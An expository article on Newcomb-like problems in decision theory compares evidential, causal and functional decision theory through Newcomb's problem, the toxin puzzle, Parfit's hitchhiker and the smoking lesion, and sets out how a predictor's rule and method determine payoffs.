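# Newcomb-like problems: how predictors reward and penalise decision theories

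## Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. A Predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. It puts a large prize in one of the boxes if it forecasts that she will take only that box, and otherwise leaves that box empty. The agent then chooses. Her choice comes too late to affect the prize, yet people who take only that box nearly always find the prize, and people who take both nearly always miss it. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about what she should do.

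In a Newcomb-like problem, the agent's choice is correlated with some feature of the world that the choice does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes some fairly realistic examples. In one, two isolated prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to cooperate. Each prisoner's decision is a good sign of the other's, although neither can influence the other.

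William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and his 1969 essay on it set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". Nozick had noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is.

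### The problem as Nozick set it

The agent faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the contents of both boxes or of only the second.

Before the agent chooses, the Predictor forecasts her choice. If it predicts that she will take only the second box, it puts the million in that box. If it predicts that she will take both boxes or let a random event decide, it leaves the second box empty. Nothing she does after that changes the contents of either box.

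The agent knows all of this except the forecast. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, includes a restatement in which Nozick specifies that the agent knows the rules, the Predictor knows that she knows them, and so on. She also knows that the Predictor has already correctly forecast many of her own choices, and the choices of many other people faced with the same two boxes. Nozick suggested picturing the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology.

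He put no number on the Predictor's record and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, supply a figure of 90 percent so that they can calculate with it. They also point out that both boxes were opaque in the original. Later writers usually let the agent see the $1,000, which makes the story easier to tell and leaves its structure alone. Taking only the opaque box has come to be known as one-boxing, and taking both as two-boxing. The payoffs are these:

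| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two principles that disagree

Nozick was interested in a clash between two principles that decision theorists had relied on without much worry. One is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an act if it turns out better than its rival in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in both columns, so the agent can apply dominance without knowing which column she is in.

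Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the same thought, which goes back to Nozick. In its example, the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without seeing the signal or even having such a friend.

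The other principle is to maximise expected value, which means weighting each possible payoff of an act by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest total. If an agent takes both boxes, the Predictor almost certainly predicted this, so she will almost certainly get $1,000. If she takes one box, she will almost certainly get $1,000,000. She should therefore take one box, on any ordinary view of what money is worth.

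Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed cheating or rejected the terms of the problem. Many of the one-boxers objected that the dominance argument only works if the probabilities of the columns stay the same whichever row the agent picks, and that here they plainly don't. The table could equally have columns for "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row is better in both columns. Both tables describe the situation accurately, so we need a further argument for using one rather than the other to guide the choice.

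Nozick had already considered the readers' proposal in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. T had neither the disease nor the leaning. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school. Becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the man's career is evidence about who his father was but does not affect it. He concluded that we should set aside dominance only if the act affects the state, and that a merely probabilistic link between them is not enough.

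*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out a standard objection to examples like this one, known as the tickle defence. On this view, the man can already feel which career attracts him, and once he has taken that into account, choosing it gives him no further evidence about his genes. Nozick also did not think that an easy case could settle a hard one by itself. He wrote in Gardner's column that anyone who offers such a parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder, without giving a reason to decide the two cases differently. He applied this to one-boxers too, some of whom had said that the problem was really the same as one in which the agent moves first and in the open.

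### Evidential and causal decision theory

Later philosophers turned the two sides into general theories. Under both, an agent should maximise expected value, but the theories use different probabilities to calculate it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over the possible states S of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given that the agent performs the act, and u(A, S) is how much she values the outcome.

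Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they can be expected to bring about. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend, causally, on what she does now. The probability of K carries no condition on the act. An older version, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972, uses the probability of a statement such as "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one box". Since the act does not cause the forecast, that probability is simply the probability that the forecast was one box, and the two versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

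Now for the numbers, starting with EDT. Let p be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and let value be proportional to money. One-boxing is worth

p × $1,000,000

and two-boxing is worth

(1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

because a two-boxer gets the million only if the Predictor has slipped up, and gets the thousand regardless. The first figure is larger when 2p × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. At p = 0.99 the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000.

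The threshold is so low that a Predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would lead a follower of EDT to forgo the $1,000. It is low because it equals one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and that ratio is small. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55, a case that the statistician Radford Neal also mentions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

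Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right 60 percent of the time. Neal doubts this and thinks many people would still take one. At that accuracy, EDT still favours one box by $199,000, so if Nozick was right, many one-boxers are not following EDT, at least if they value money in proportion to its amount.

In this calculation, p must be the Predictor's accuracy among one-boxers and also its accuracy among two-boxers. High overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that the Predictor forecasts two boxes for everybody. Ninety-nine percent of its forecasts are correct, but no one-boxer ever finds a million, so a follower of EDT would take both boxes. The value of p must also hold for the particular agent who is choosing. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that, given her choice, nothing the agent knows about herself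 should change the probability she gives to a correct forecast. An agent with good reason to think she is unlike the people in the Predictor's record cannot simply assume that its success rate applies to her.

For CDT, let q be the probability the agent gives to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the Predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this holds even if the Predictor is perfect. A one-boxer would then be certain of her million, but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

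If an agent expects to take both boxes and therefore thinks the opaque box is probably empty, with q at 0.01, CDT values two-boxing at $11,000. EDT gives the same value when p is 0.99, so the two theories disagree only about one-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at $990,000, because the agent supposes that she is a one-boxer and revises her opinion of the box to fit. CDT values it at $10,000, because she keeps her current opinion of the box and works out what she would get by taking only the opaque one.

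### Functional decision theory

The third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is much younger. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to think of her choice as the output of a decision procedure, a fixed method for getting from information and goals to an act. FDT recommends the output that would be best for that procedure to give wherever someone runs it or predicts it. The Predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so if the procedure yields "one box", the model very probably yielded "one box" too, and the million is there. With 99 percent accuracy, the expected payoff is again $990,000 for one box against $11,000 for two, so a follower of FDT takes one box. She would disagree with a follower of EDT where a correlation has nothing to do with anyone modelling her decision. A gene does not model the decision of the man with two possible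 fathers, so under FDT he could go to graduate school. Few academic philosophers have adopted FDT. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory struggles for acceptance in academic philosophy and why he thinks it is wrong. FDT's formal definition comes later, with the detailed calculations.

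### Five things to keep apart

It is easy to make mistakes when discussing predictors, because several facts about an agent usually agree but can differ: what she says she believes or intends, what she actually believes (including about her own future conduct), her decision procedure, her disposition, and what she does. Her disposition is the fact about her that settles what she would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises.

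Suppose that Tom borrows a ladder and tells his neighbour that he will return it on Sunday, though privately he thinks Wednesday is more likely. He has no rule about returning things and does whatever is least trouble at the moment. Once the ladder is in his garage, he would keep it for months if nobody asked for it and return it at once if somebody did. On Sunday the neighbour walks past and mentions the ladder, and Tom returns it that afternoon. He kept his promise, contrary to his own expectation, only because she asked. If he later wants to borrow a saw when she is about to go abroad, his promise and his return of the ladder are both poor evidence that he will bring the saw back, because she needs to know what he would do without a reminder.

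Intention and disposition can also differ in Newcomb's problem. Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* planned to set their minds on one box while the Predictor was still gathering data, and hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the Predictor. If their hope was well founded, they were disposed to take both boxes despite their announced intention to take one.

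Many one-boxers thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the Predictor. Nozick corrected them by pointing out that someone who accepts the argument takes both boxes while fully expecting to leave with $1,000. Followers of EDT and FDT both take one box, but they reach that choice by different procedures. Some causal decision theorists judge the rationality of a disposition separately from that of the act. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent who sees the problem coming would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is still irrational when the moment arrives.

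## Identifying what the payoff depends on

The first step in analysing a Newcomb-like problem is to write down the rule that determines the agent's payoff and list every fact about the agent that the rule uses. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect Predictor, the Predictor first puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then takes one box or both and keeps what is inside. This rule uses what she would do when facing the boxes and what she actually does, but not her name, age, genes, opinion of causal decision theory or anything she told the Predictor beforehand.

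A Predictor must learn about the agent from something, perhaps a brain scan or a long conversation. This source belongs on the list of things her payoff depends on if changing it, while holding her choice fixed, would change her payoff. For example, if she takes one box and would find the million whatever was said in the conversation, the conversation was only a source of evidence. It belongs on the list if a different conversation would have cost her the million even though she still took one box.

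### Acts, dispositions and methods

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) sorts decision problems by which facts about the agent the rules use to set the payoff. In the simplest, action-determined problems, the rules use only acts she has already performed. In one example, Randy chooses between two buttons. The brown one trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange one pops a balloon that releases $10,000. Knowing which button Randy pressed is enough to work out what he gets.

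Newcomb's problem would be action-determined if the Predictor filled the opaque box after watching the agent choose but before she opened it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a puzzle around a Predictor that might work this way. Yudkowsky remarks that any decision theorist who knew that it did would take one box. The boxes and sums are the same as in Nozick's version, so the controversy must come from the order of events and what the rule can depend on at each step.

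A problem is decision-determined if the rule mentions only what the agent does or would do in decisions she faces during the problem. Yudkowsky calls this fact about her the "decision-type"; the previous section called it a disposition. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because its seven o'clock step uses her disposition before she has acted on it, and its eight o'clock step uses the same disposition to settle which boxes she takes. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "the button Randy pressed" with "the button Randy would press" without changing anyone's payoff. The reverse replacement fails in Newcomb's problem, because at seven o'clock the agent has not yet done anything with the boxes.

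In a method-dependent problem, two agents can make the same choice and get different payoffs because they reached it differently. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligent being shows a parent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by taking whichever box comes first alphabetically, and it can watch her thoughts. If she picks A because she has worked out that this will save her daughter, the daughter dies, even though picking A for its place in the alphabet would have saved her. In a gentler version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if the Predictor expects her to choose alphabetically.

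Some payoffs depend on facts other than the agent's choice or her method of choosing. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives slight protection. Of people with the gene, 89 percent die of an abscess if they chew gum and 99 percent if they don't. For people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Gum-avoiders live longer on the whole because few of them have the gene. But a gum-avoider's risk is 99 percent if she has the gene and 11 percent if she doesn't, so knowing an agent's choice isn't enough to compute her prospects.

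*What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, similarly separates theories of the best act, theories of the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly, and theories of how to build a physical agent with limited computing power. Real problems seldom fit neatly into one class. Limits on computing power make most of them at least slightly method-dependent, because a person who takes an hour to decide loses time that a quicker thinker keeps, though decision theorists usually ignore this lost time.

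The classification matters because agents who follow CDT do as well as anyone can on action-determined problems but may do worse on other problems. There is a separate dispute about which classes of problem are a fair test of a decision theory.

### Why the observed record is not enough

One might hope to classify a problem by looking at how people have fared in it. If everyone who made the same choice got the same payoff, nothing but the choice would seem to matter. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample with two vaccines that both make people ill for a while. Nearly everybody has taken vaccine A, and they were all ill for a week. A few people have taken vaccine B, and they were all ill for a month. But there are two genotypes, and the vaccines affect them differently:

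| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Second genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who tried vaccine B had the first genotype, so the record looks as if the outcome depended only on the choice of vaccine. People who don't know about the coincidence aren't foolish to avoid vaccine B. Once they know their genotypes and how each vaccine would affect them, those with the second genotype are foolish to take vaccine A and those with the first are sensible to take it, even though both groups are ill for a week.

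Yudkowsky concludes that the rule itself, which he calls the mechanism, must be decision-determined, and that a record in which the same choice always earned the same payoff is not enough. Nate Soares describes a game that illustrates this in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, though he uses it for another purpose. Every player submits a computer program that presses either a green or a blue button. The host looks at which button your program will press and pays $10 to everyone whose program presses the other one. Within any round, all the players whose programs press green get the same amount, and so do all those whose programs press blue. But you get nothing whichever button your program presses, because the host's rule singles out your program.

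A problem can be decision-determined even when agents who make the same choice get different payoffs. Suppose the Predictor fills the opaque box with 90 percent probability for anyone who would take only that box. Some one-boxers will find $1 million and others nothing, but they all have the same chance. The problem would no longer be decision-determined if the Predictor's accuracy depended on how agents reach their decisions. If it predicted 99 percent of impulsive one-boxers correctly but only 60 percent of deliberative ones, one-boxing would be worth an average of $990,000 to an impulsive agent and $600,000 to a deliberative one. To rule this out, Yudkowsky assumes that the Predictor is equally reliable whatever method the agent uses.

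### Four agents and four Predictors

These rules are easiest to compare by applying several of them to the same agents. Four agents are about to face the boxes. They all think they are dealing with the usual Predictor, so changing the rule will not affect what they do.

- Ada says that she will take one box, expects to, and will. She follows FDT.
- Ben says that he will take one box but privately plans to take both, and he will. He follows CDT.
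- Cora says that she will take both boxes and believes it, because a teacher has persuaded her that two-boxing is right. In practice, though, she has always made decisions by asking which act would be the best news, as EDT recommends. When she sees the boxes she will do so again and take one.
- Dev says that he will take both boxes, expects to, and will. He follows CDT.

Now consider four Predictors, each of which fills the opaque box on a different condition. One does so if the agent says that she will take one box, another if she sincerely believes that she will, another if she follows EDT, and the last if she would in fact take one box. Each of them is infallible about the fact it uses. The agents receive:

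| | Rule uses speech | Rule uses sincere belief | Rule uses theory (EDT) | Rule uses coming choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: says one, takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Ben: says one, takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cora: says both, takes one | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Dev: says both, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

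When the rule is based on what people say, Ben earns $1,000 more by lying than Ada does by being honest. Cora gets nothing, because she says she will take both boxes and then doesn't take the visible $1,000.

A Predictor that can detect sincere belief is not fooled by Ben but is still wrong about Cora. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains how someone can be in Cora's position. A player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill, whereas a player who decides to throw the match relies on whatever she thinks counts in favour of losing. Both expect to lose, but they have answered different questions, and answering one does not answer the other. In Hieronymi's more extreme case, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you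 will walk, but to walk intentionally you must still decide to, by thinking about what is good about walking. Cora's expectation is also a prediction. It rests on what she knows about her opinions, and she has not yet asked herself, with the boxes in front of her, what to do.

The rule that uses the agent's theory creates a method-dependent problem, because it treats the two one-boxers differently although they make the same choice. Yudkowsky imagines a Predictor that leaves the box empty for all followers of some theory Q, whatever they would choose. Everyone who understood this rule would take both boxes, including the followers of Q, because leaving the $1,000 behind would gain them nothing.

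Only the rule that uses the agent's upcoming choice pays Ada and Cora the same amount. Under that rule, how an agent reaches the choice doesn't affect the payoff. Yudkowsky makes this point in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where he calls the Predictor Omega: "Omega just cares where we go, not how we got there." Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same feature when they deny that Newcomb's problem is like one in which the Predictor rewards people for choosing alphabetically.

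It also explains why Ben's pretence does him no good against this Predictor. He could make a more convincing speech, or talk himself into a temporary resolve, and the rule would still use only the fact that he ends up taking both boxes. To change the forecast, he would have to become someone who takes one box. Yudkowsky compares such manoeuvres to those of a rabbi he knew, who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi held that this was permissible if he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Yudkowsky stipulates that this kind of trick does not work on the Predictor. Anything the agent controls is part of her decision, including a last-minute change of mind. If a seizure sometimes makes her hand grab the wrong box, that should be treated as a chance event after the decision.

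### Nozick's coin

By this standard, Newcomb's problem as Nozick first published it is method-dependent, because the opaque box is empty if the Predictor expects the agent to choose at random. Nozick's footnote applies this rule to tossing a coin and to letting the choice depend on whether the next thing the agent sees is blue. An agent who tosses a coin and ends up with one box therefore gets nothing, while an agent who deliberates and takes one box gets $1,000,000. The coin-tosser makes $500 on average, because half the time she takes both boxes and collects the visible $1,000.

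Yudkowsky removes the special rule and supposes instead that either the agent has no coin or the Predictor has a good enough physical model to foresee how the coin will land. The coin-tosser then finds a million whenever the toss has her take one box, and she averages $500,500. She would average the same if the Predictor couldn't foresee the toss but put in a share of the million equal to the probability that she will take one box.

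One could object that tossing a coin is a third choice, alongside taking one box and taking both. Nozick's rule would then assign a payoff to each of the three choices, and the original problem would be decision-determined after all. Yudkowsky's verdict depends on treating a coin-tosser who ends up with one box as having made the same choice as a deliberate one-boxer. This matters little to the main dispute, because CDT, EDT and FDT each recommend a definite answer to Newcomb's problem and so give their followers no reason to toss a coin.

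### A reward for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a puzzle that closely resembles Newcomb's, the payoff depends on what the agent intends and not on what she does. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you are then free to change your mind and not drink.

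If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it after the scan, you do not intend to drink the toxin. At most, as Kavka puts it, you "intend to intend" to. Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself another reason to drink, such as arranging to lose all your assets to your least favourite political party, or to be killed by a hitman, if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, points out that the contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, you mutter that you will drink the toxin, without much hope that this amounts to intending it.

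Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. You have a million-dollar incentive to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. If an intention were just a command you give yourself, you could give it at midnight and collect the money. Kavka argues that reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe.

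The payoff in this problem depends on your intention at midnight and, because the toxin makes you ill, on whether you drink. Someone who sincerely intends to drink but changes her mind at breakfast gets the million and stays well. Someone who never intends to drink, and doesn't, also stays well but gets nothing. Neither of them drinks, yet their payoffs differ by a million dollars, so the problem is not decision-determined. The first person gets the best possible result, but nobody can get it by planning to change their mind.

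If the billionaire paid people according to whether they would drink, and a reliable Predictor told him who would, this would be a decision-determined problem much like Newcomb's. The agent would give up a day's health where the one-boxer gives up $1,000, although she could check her bank balance before drinking. Kavka deliberately rules out this reading. His agent remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners all drank the toxin. But her nephew, a private investigator, discovers either that she is the first person to receive the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers, so drinking is not even a sign of having won.

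A less capable scanner would raise the value of a convincing lie. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models a version in which you state your intention to a lie detector. You can intend to drink or not, and tell the truth about it or not, which gives four options. Wapner reports current estimates that such tests are 70 to 80 percent accurate. At 75 percent, someone who truthfully says that she intends to drink has an expected prize of $750,000, against $250,000 for someone who says so falsely. Having the intention therefore still adds $500,000 to the expected prize, far more than most people would want for a day's illness. Wapner concludes that the course of action his model recommends is irrational, so a rational player cannot follow it. Kavka's difficulty remains, because knowing how much an intention is worth does not give you a reason to drink.

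### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the predictor is an ordinary person. Suppose my car breaks down in a desert. You are a stranger and the only other driver nearby. I promise you a large sum to drive me home, but I can pay you only once I am there. I never do what I believe will be worse for me, and I know this about myself. Once I am home, paying you would be worse for me than not paying, so I know that I would break my promise. You can always tell from my face or voice when I am lying, so you see that I know this and leave me in the desert.

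Parfit considered the objection that the traveller could simply decide to keep his promise, since that decision would get him rescued. Parfit answered that the traveller cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. Kavka made a similar point about the toxin. The traveller has an excellent reason to be someone who will pay, but he foresees no reason to pay.

Most people now tell the version of the story in Yudkowsky and Soares. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Three kinds of traveller might ask her for a lift. The liar promises to pay and knows that he won't. The mistaken promiser sincerely believes that he will pay, but once he is safe in the city he will see no reason to. The payer promises to pay and will.

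Each traveller's expected loss depends heavily on what the driver can detect. The table gives this loss for a driver who believes whatever travellers tell her, one who detects lies, and one who forecasts whether they will pay. The lie detection and the forecasts are both 99 percent accurate.

| | Driver believes promises | Driver detects lies | Driver forecasts payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
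| Mistaken promiser | $0 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Payer | $1,000 | $10,990 | $10,990 |

The mistaken promiser does best against the lie detector, because he passes the test as often as the payer does and then keeps his $1,000. Lie detectors respond to what people believe about themselves, and he falsely believes that he will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this case out by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do in the city, so anyone who would not pay knows it and can promise only by lying. Without that assumption, an agent might survive the desert by misunderstanding herself, and we could not infer from her survival whether it was wise to be a person who pays.

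Hieronymi's distinction also applies to the payer, who may be certain in the desert that she will pay and still have a decision to make in the city. Hieronymi argues that certainty about one's future conduct does not make a decision pointless, so long as the conduct depends on the decision. We might be sure that a friend will keep a promise, and she might be just as sure, perhaps on our word, but she still has to make up her mind when the time comes. By contrast, it makes no sense to decide whether to die someday, because no decision of ours will change the answer. The payer is certain that the driver will get the money because she is certain of how she will decide, so she could not reasonably treat the payment as something that will happen whatever she decides.

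The hitchhiker case also raises a difficulty for the definition of a decision-determined problem. Yudkowsky allows the rule to mention only decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. But if the driver leaves the traveller behind because he predicts that the traveller wouldn't pay, the traveller never reaches the city and never faces the decision whether to pay. Read strictly, the definition excludes the case that Yudkowsky uses to defend his approach. It is better to count any decision that the agent could face in the problem, including one that the forecast prevents her from reaching.

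### Is a decision any different from a belief?

It may seem arbitrary to reward people for a decision they have not yet made. Suppose a powerful being paid a million dollars to anyone who believed that the sky was green. The belief would be profitable, but nobody would call it reasonable, because we form beliefs to get the world right and the prize has nothing to do with that purpose. The objection, as Yudkowsky states it, is that Newcomb's Predictor likewise rewards decisions for something unrelated to their purpose, which is to bring about good results by acting. If someone also hands out prizes for the process of deciding, we should expect some strange agents to prosper.

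Yudkowsky replies that the driver in the desert cares whether the traveller will pay her, not whether he is rational or virtuous. Suppose that the rescue costs her $20 in food and petrol and that she will stop only for a profit. A traveller is then worth picking up if he will give her $100, but not if he will give her nothing. She could think of travellers as sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when carried out of the desert. If she is unsure which sort she has found, she profits on average as long as the chance of payment is above 20 percent. She responds to the traveller's future conduct because it affects her, whereas the being who pays people for believing the sky is green gains nothing from their belief. Any self-interested person who can make such forecasts has a motive to use them.

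In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that people do this to one another constantly. We form first impressions almost at once and read facial expressions that others can't fully control. At Google, when he needed half a dozen team leaders to approve a project, he tailored each pitch to how he expected that leader to decide. He also knows at least two people who are unreliable, can't hold down a job, and blame bad luck. Each time they let someone down, they think they are taking the best option available. But they can't be unreliable and still look reliable, so they never get the opportunities that others would offer someone they trusted.

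These examples answer the charge of arbitrariness, but in many of them people may be responding to something other than the agent's later choice. Soares describes a job interview in which a candidate who looks confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and if she acts boldly the interviewers laugh at her, which is worth −$10. People who know they will be bold look confident, and people who know they will be timid look shy. Once the interviewers have seen how the candidate looks, timidity is never the worse choice, but someone who expects to reason that way will look shy and won't get the job. The interviewers are responding to what the candidate expects of herself. If she sincerely expects to be bold and then loses her nerve, she still gets the job, just as the mistaken promiser gets his lift.

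People are also much less accurate than Newcomb's Predictor. Yudkowsky thinks that this affects only the size of the problem for CDT, and that even a faint dependence on the agent's disposition makes CDT's calculations slightly wrong. If a Predictor is right 50.01 percent of the time, and we count the link between choice and forecast, one-boxing is worth $500,100 and two-boxing $500,900. Two-boxing wins by $800, while CDT puts its advantage at $1,000. Both calculations recommend taking both boxes, so the error doesn't affect the decision here. It could matter when the agent must choose an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several ventures, because a small change in the estimates would slightly change the best amount.

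A defender of CDT might attribute all these dependences on disposition to ordinary causes, above all reputation, but reputation explains only some cases. If the driver goes by how a traveller has treated other drivers, his rule depends only on what the traveller has already done. The traveller's earlier payments then help cause his rescue, so a follower of CDT can pay today to get lifts in future. For the same reason, she can take one box in the first of a series of Newcomb problems if the Predictor goes by past choices. Giving up $1,000 now is worth it if it raises her chance of a later million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. She has no such reason in the last round she expects to play, or with a driver who has judged her by her face and will never hear of her again.

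## Finding out how the prediction is made

The right choice can differ between two Predictors with the same record. Suppose each has been right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers. One tests people for a gene, because nearly all carriers take both boxes and nearly everyone else takes one. The other scans each person's brain and simulates her making the decision.

The two Predictors' records look alike, but an experiment would distinguish them. Suppose we pick a hundred carriers at random and persuade them all to one-box before either Predictor examines them. The gene tester still predicts that every one of them will two-box, so they all leave with nothing. The simulator predicts that nearly all of them will one-box, and those people get the million.

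The experiment checks whether the forecast would have been different if the agent's decision procedure had given a different output. This matters most for FDT, which recommends one-boxing only if the forecast would have been different. It mostly doesn't matter for CDT, except perhaps when the Predictor simulates the agent. For EDT, the Predictor's method matters only if it affects how much evidence the choice gives about the forecast.

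### Genes, nationalities and the smoking lesion

A gene tester's forecast would have been the same whatever the agent's procedure had told her to do. The same is true of a forecast based on nationality. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, so a Predictor who knew only people's nationalities could do better than chance. An English agent who takes one box finds it empty, because the Predictor based the forecast on her nationality.

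The best-known example of a correlation that runs through a trait is the smoking lesion problem. Neal quotes a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Susan believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she has the lesion. As far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke. CDT and FDT both imply this, since smoking does not give her the lesion and the lesion does not model her decision. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be bad news about her health.

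Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which came up earlier in the case of the man with two possible fathers. Suppose that 500 people have the lesion, 500 do not, and the lesion works by producing a craving. Of the people with the lesion, 400 have the craving, and so do 100 of the people without it. Four in five people with the craving smoke, as do one in five people without the craving, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 68 percent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 32 percent of non-smokers. But among people with the craving, 80 percent of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion. If Susan can feel the craving, she already has evidence that she probably has the lesion, and smoking would add no more, so EDT lets her smoke. For the same reason, EDT would have her take both boxes from the gene tester if the gene worked through an inclination she could feel.

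The defence fails if the lesion affects how people decide rather than what they want, because Susan can't tell what she will decide until she has decided. Ahmed and the philosopher Ellery Eells both considered and dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Eells argued that rational people all use the right decision rule, so a lesion could affect only their beliefs and desires.

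Neal replies to Ahmed with a story in which everyone wants to smoke and knows about the correlation, so only a difference in decision rules could explain who smokes. He replies to Eells that, whichever side is right, the long argument over Newcomb's problem shows that people can think carefully about decision theory and still be wrong for decades.

In Neal's story, a follower of EDT abstains. Suppose she can pay a small fee to find out whether she has the lesion. Neal thinks that under EDT she should pay, and then smoke whatever the result. He finds this clearly irrational, since she could smoke now and save the fee. Ahmed had already answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. Before the test, the agent's act is evidence about something she cares about, and afterwards it is not, so she faces two different problems, which can have different answers. Her choices are consistent, but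 she pays so that smoking will no longer be bad news, and paying doesn't change her chance of having the lesion.

### Statistics about groups of people

Neal's own Predictor uses statistics about people and needs no technology that we lack. He first sets out what a genuine Newcomb problem requires, besides the conditions on accuracy described earlier:

- The participants are human beings. Some of them will take one box and some will take two, and at least some of them think carefully. They can't all be perfectly rational, because they would then all choose alike and forecasting would be trivial.
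- The Predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. The participant starts her final deliberation only after it has filled the boxes, and she has pencil, paper and plenty of time.
- She cares only about the money she gets from this one game.

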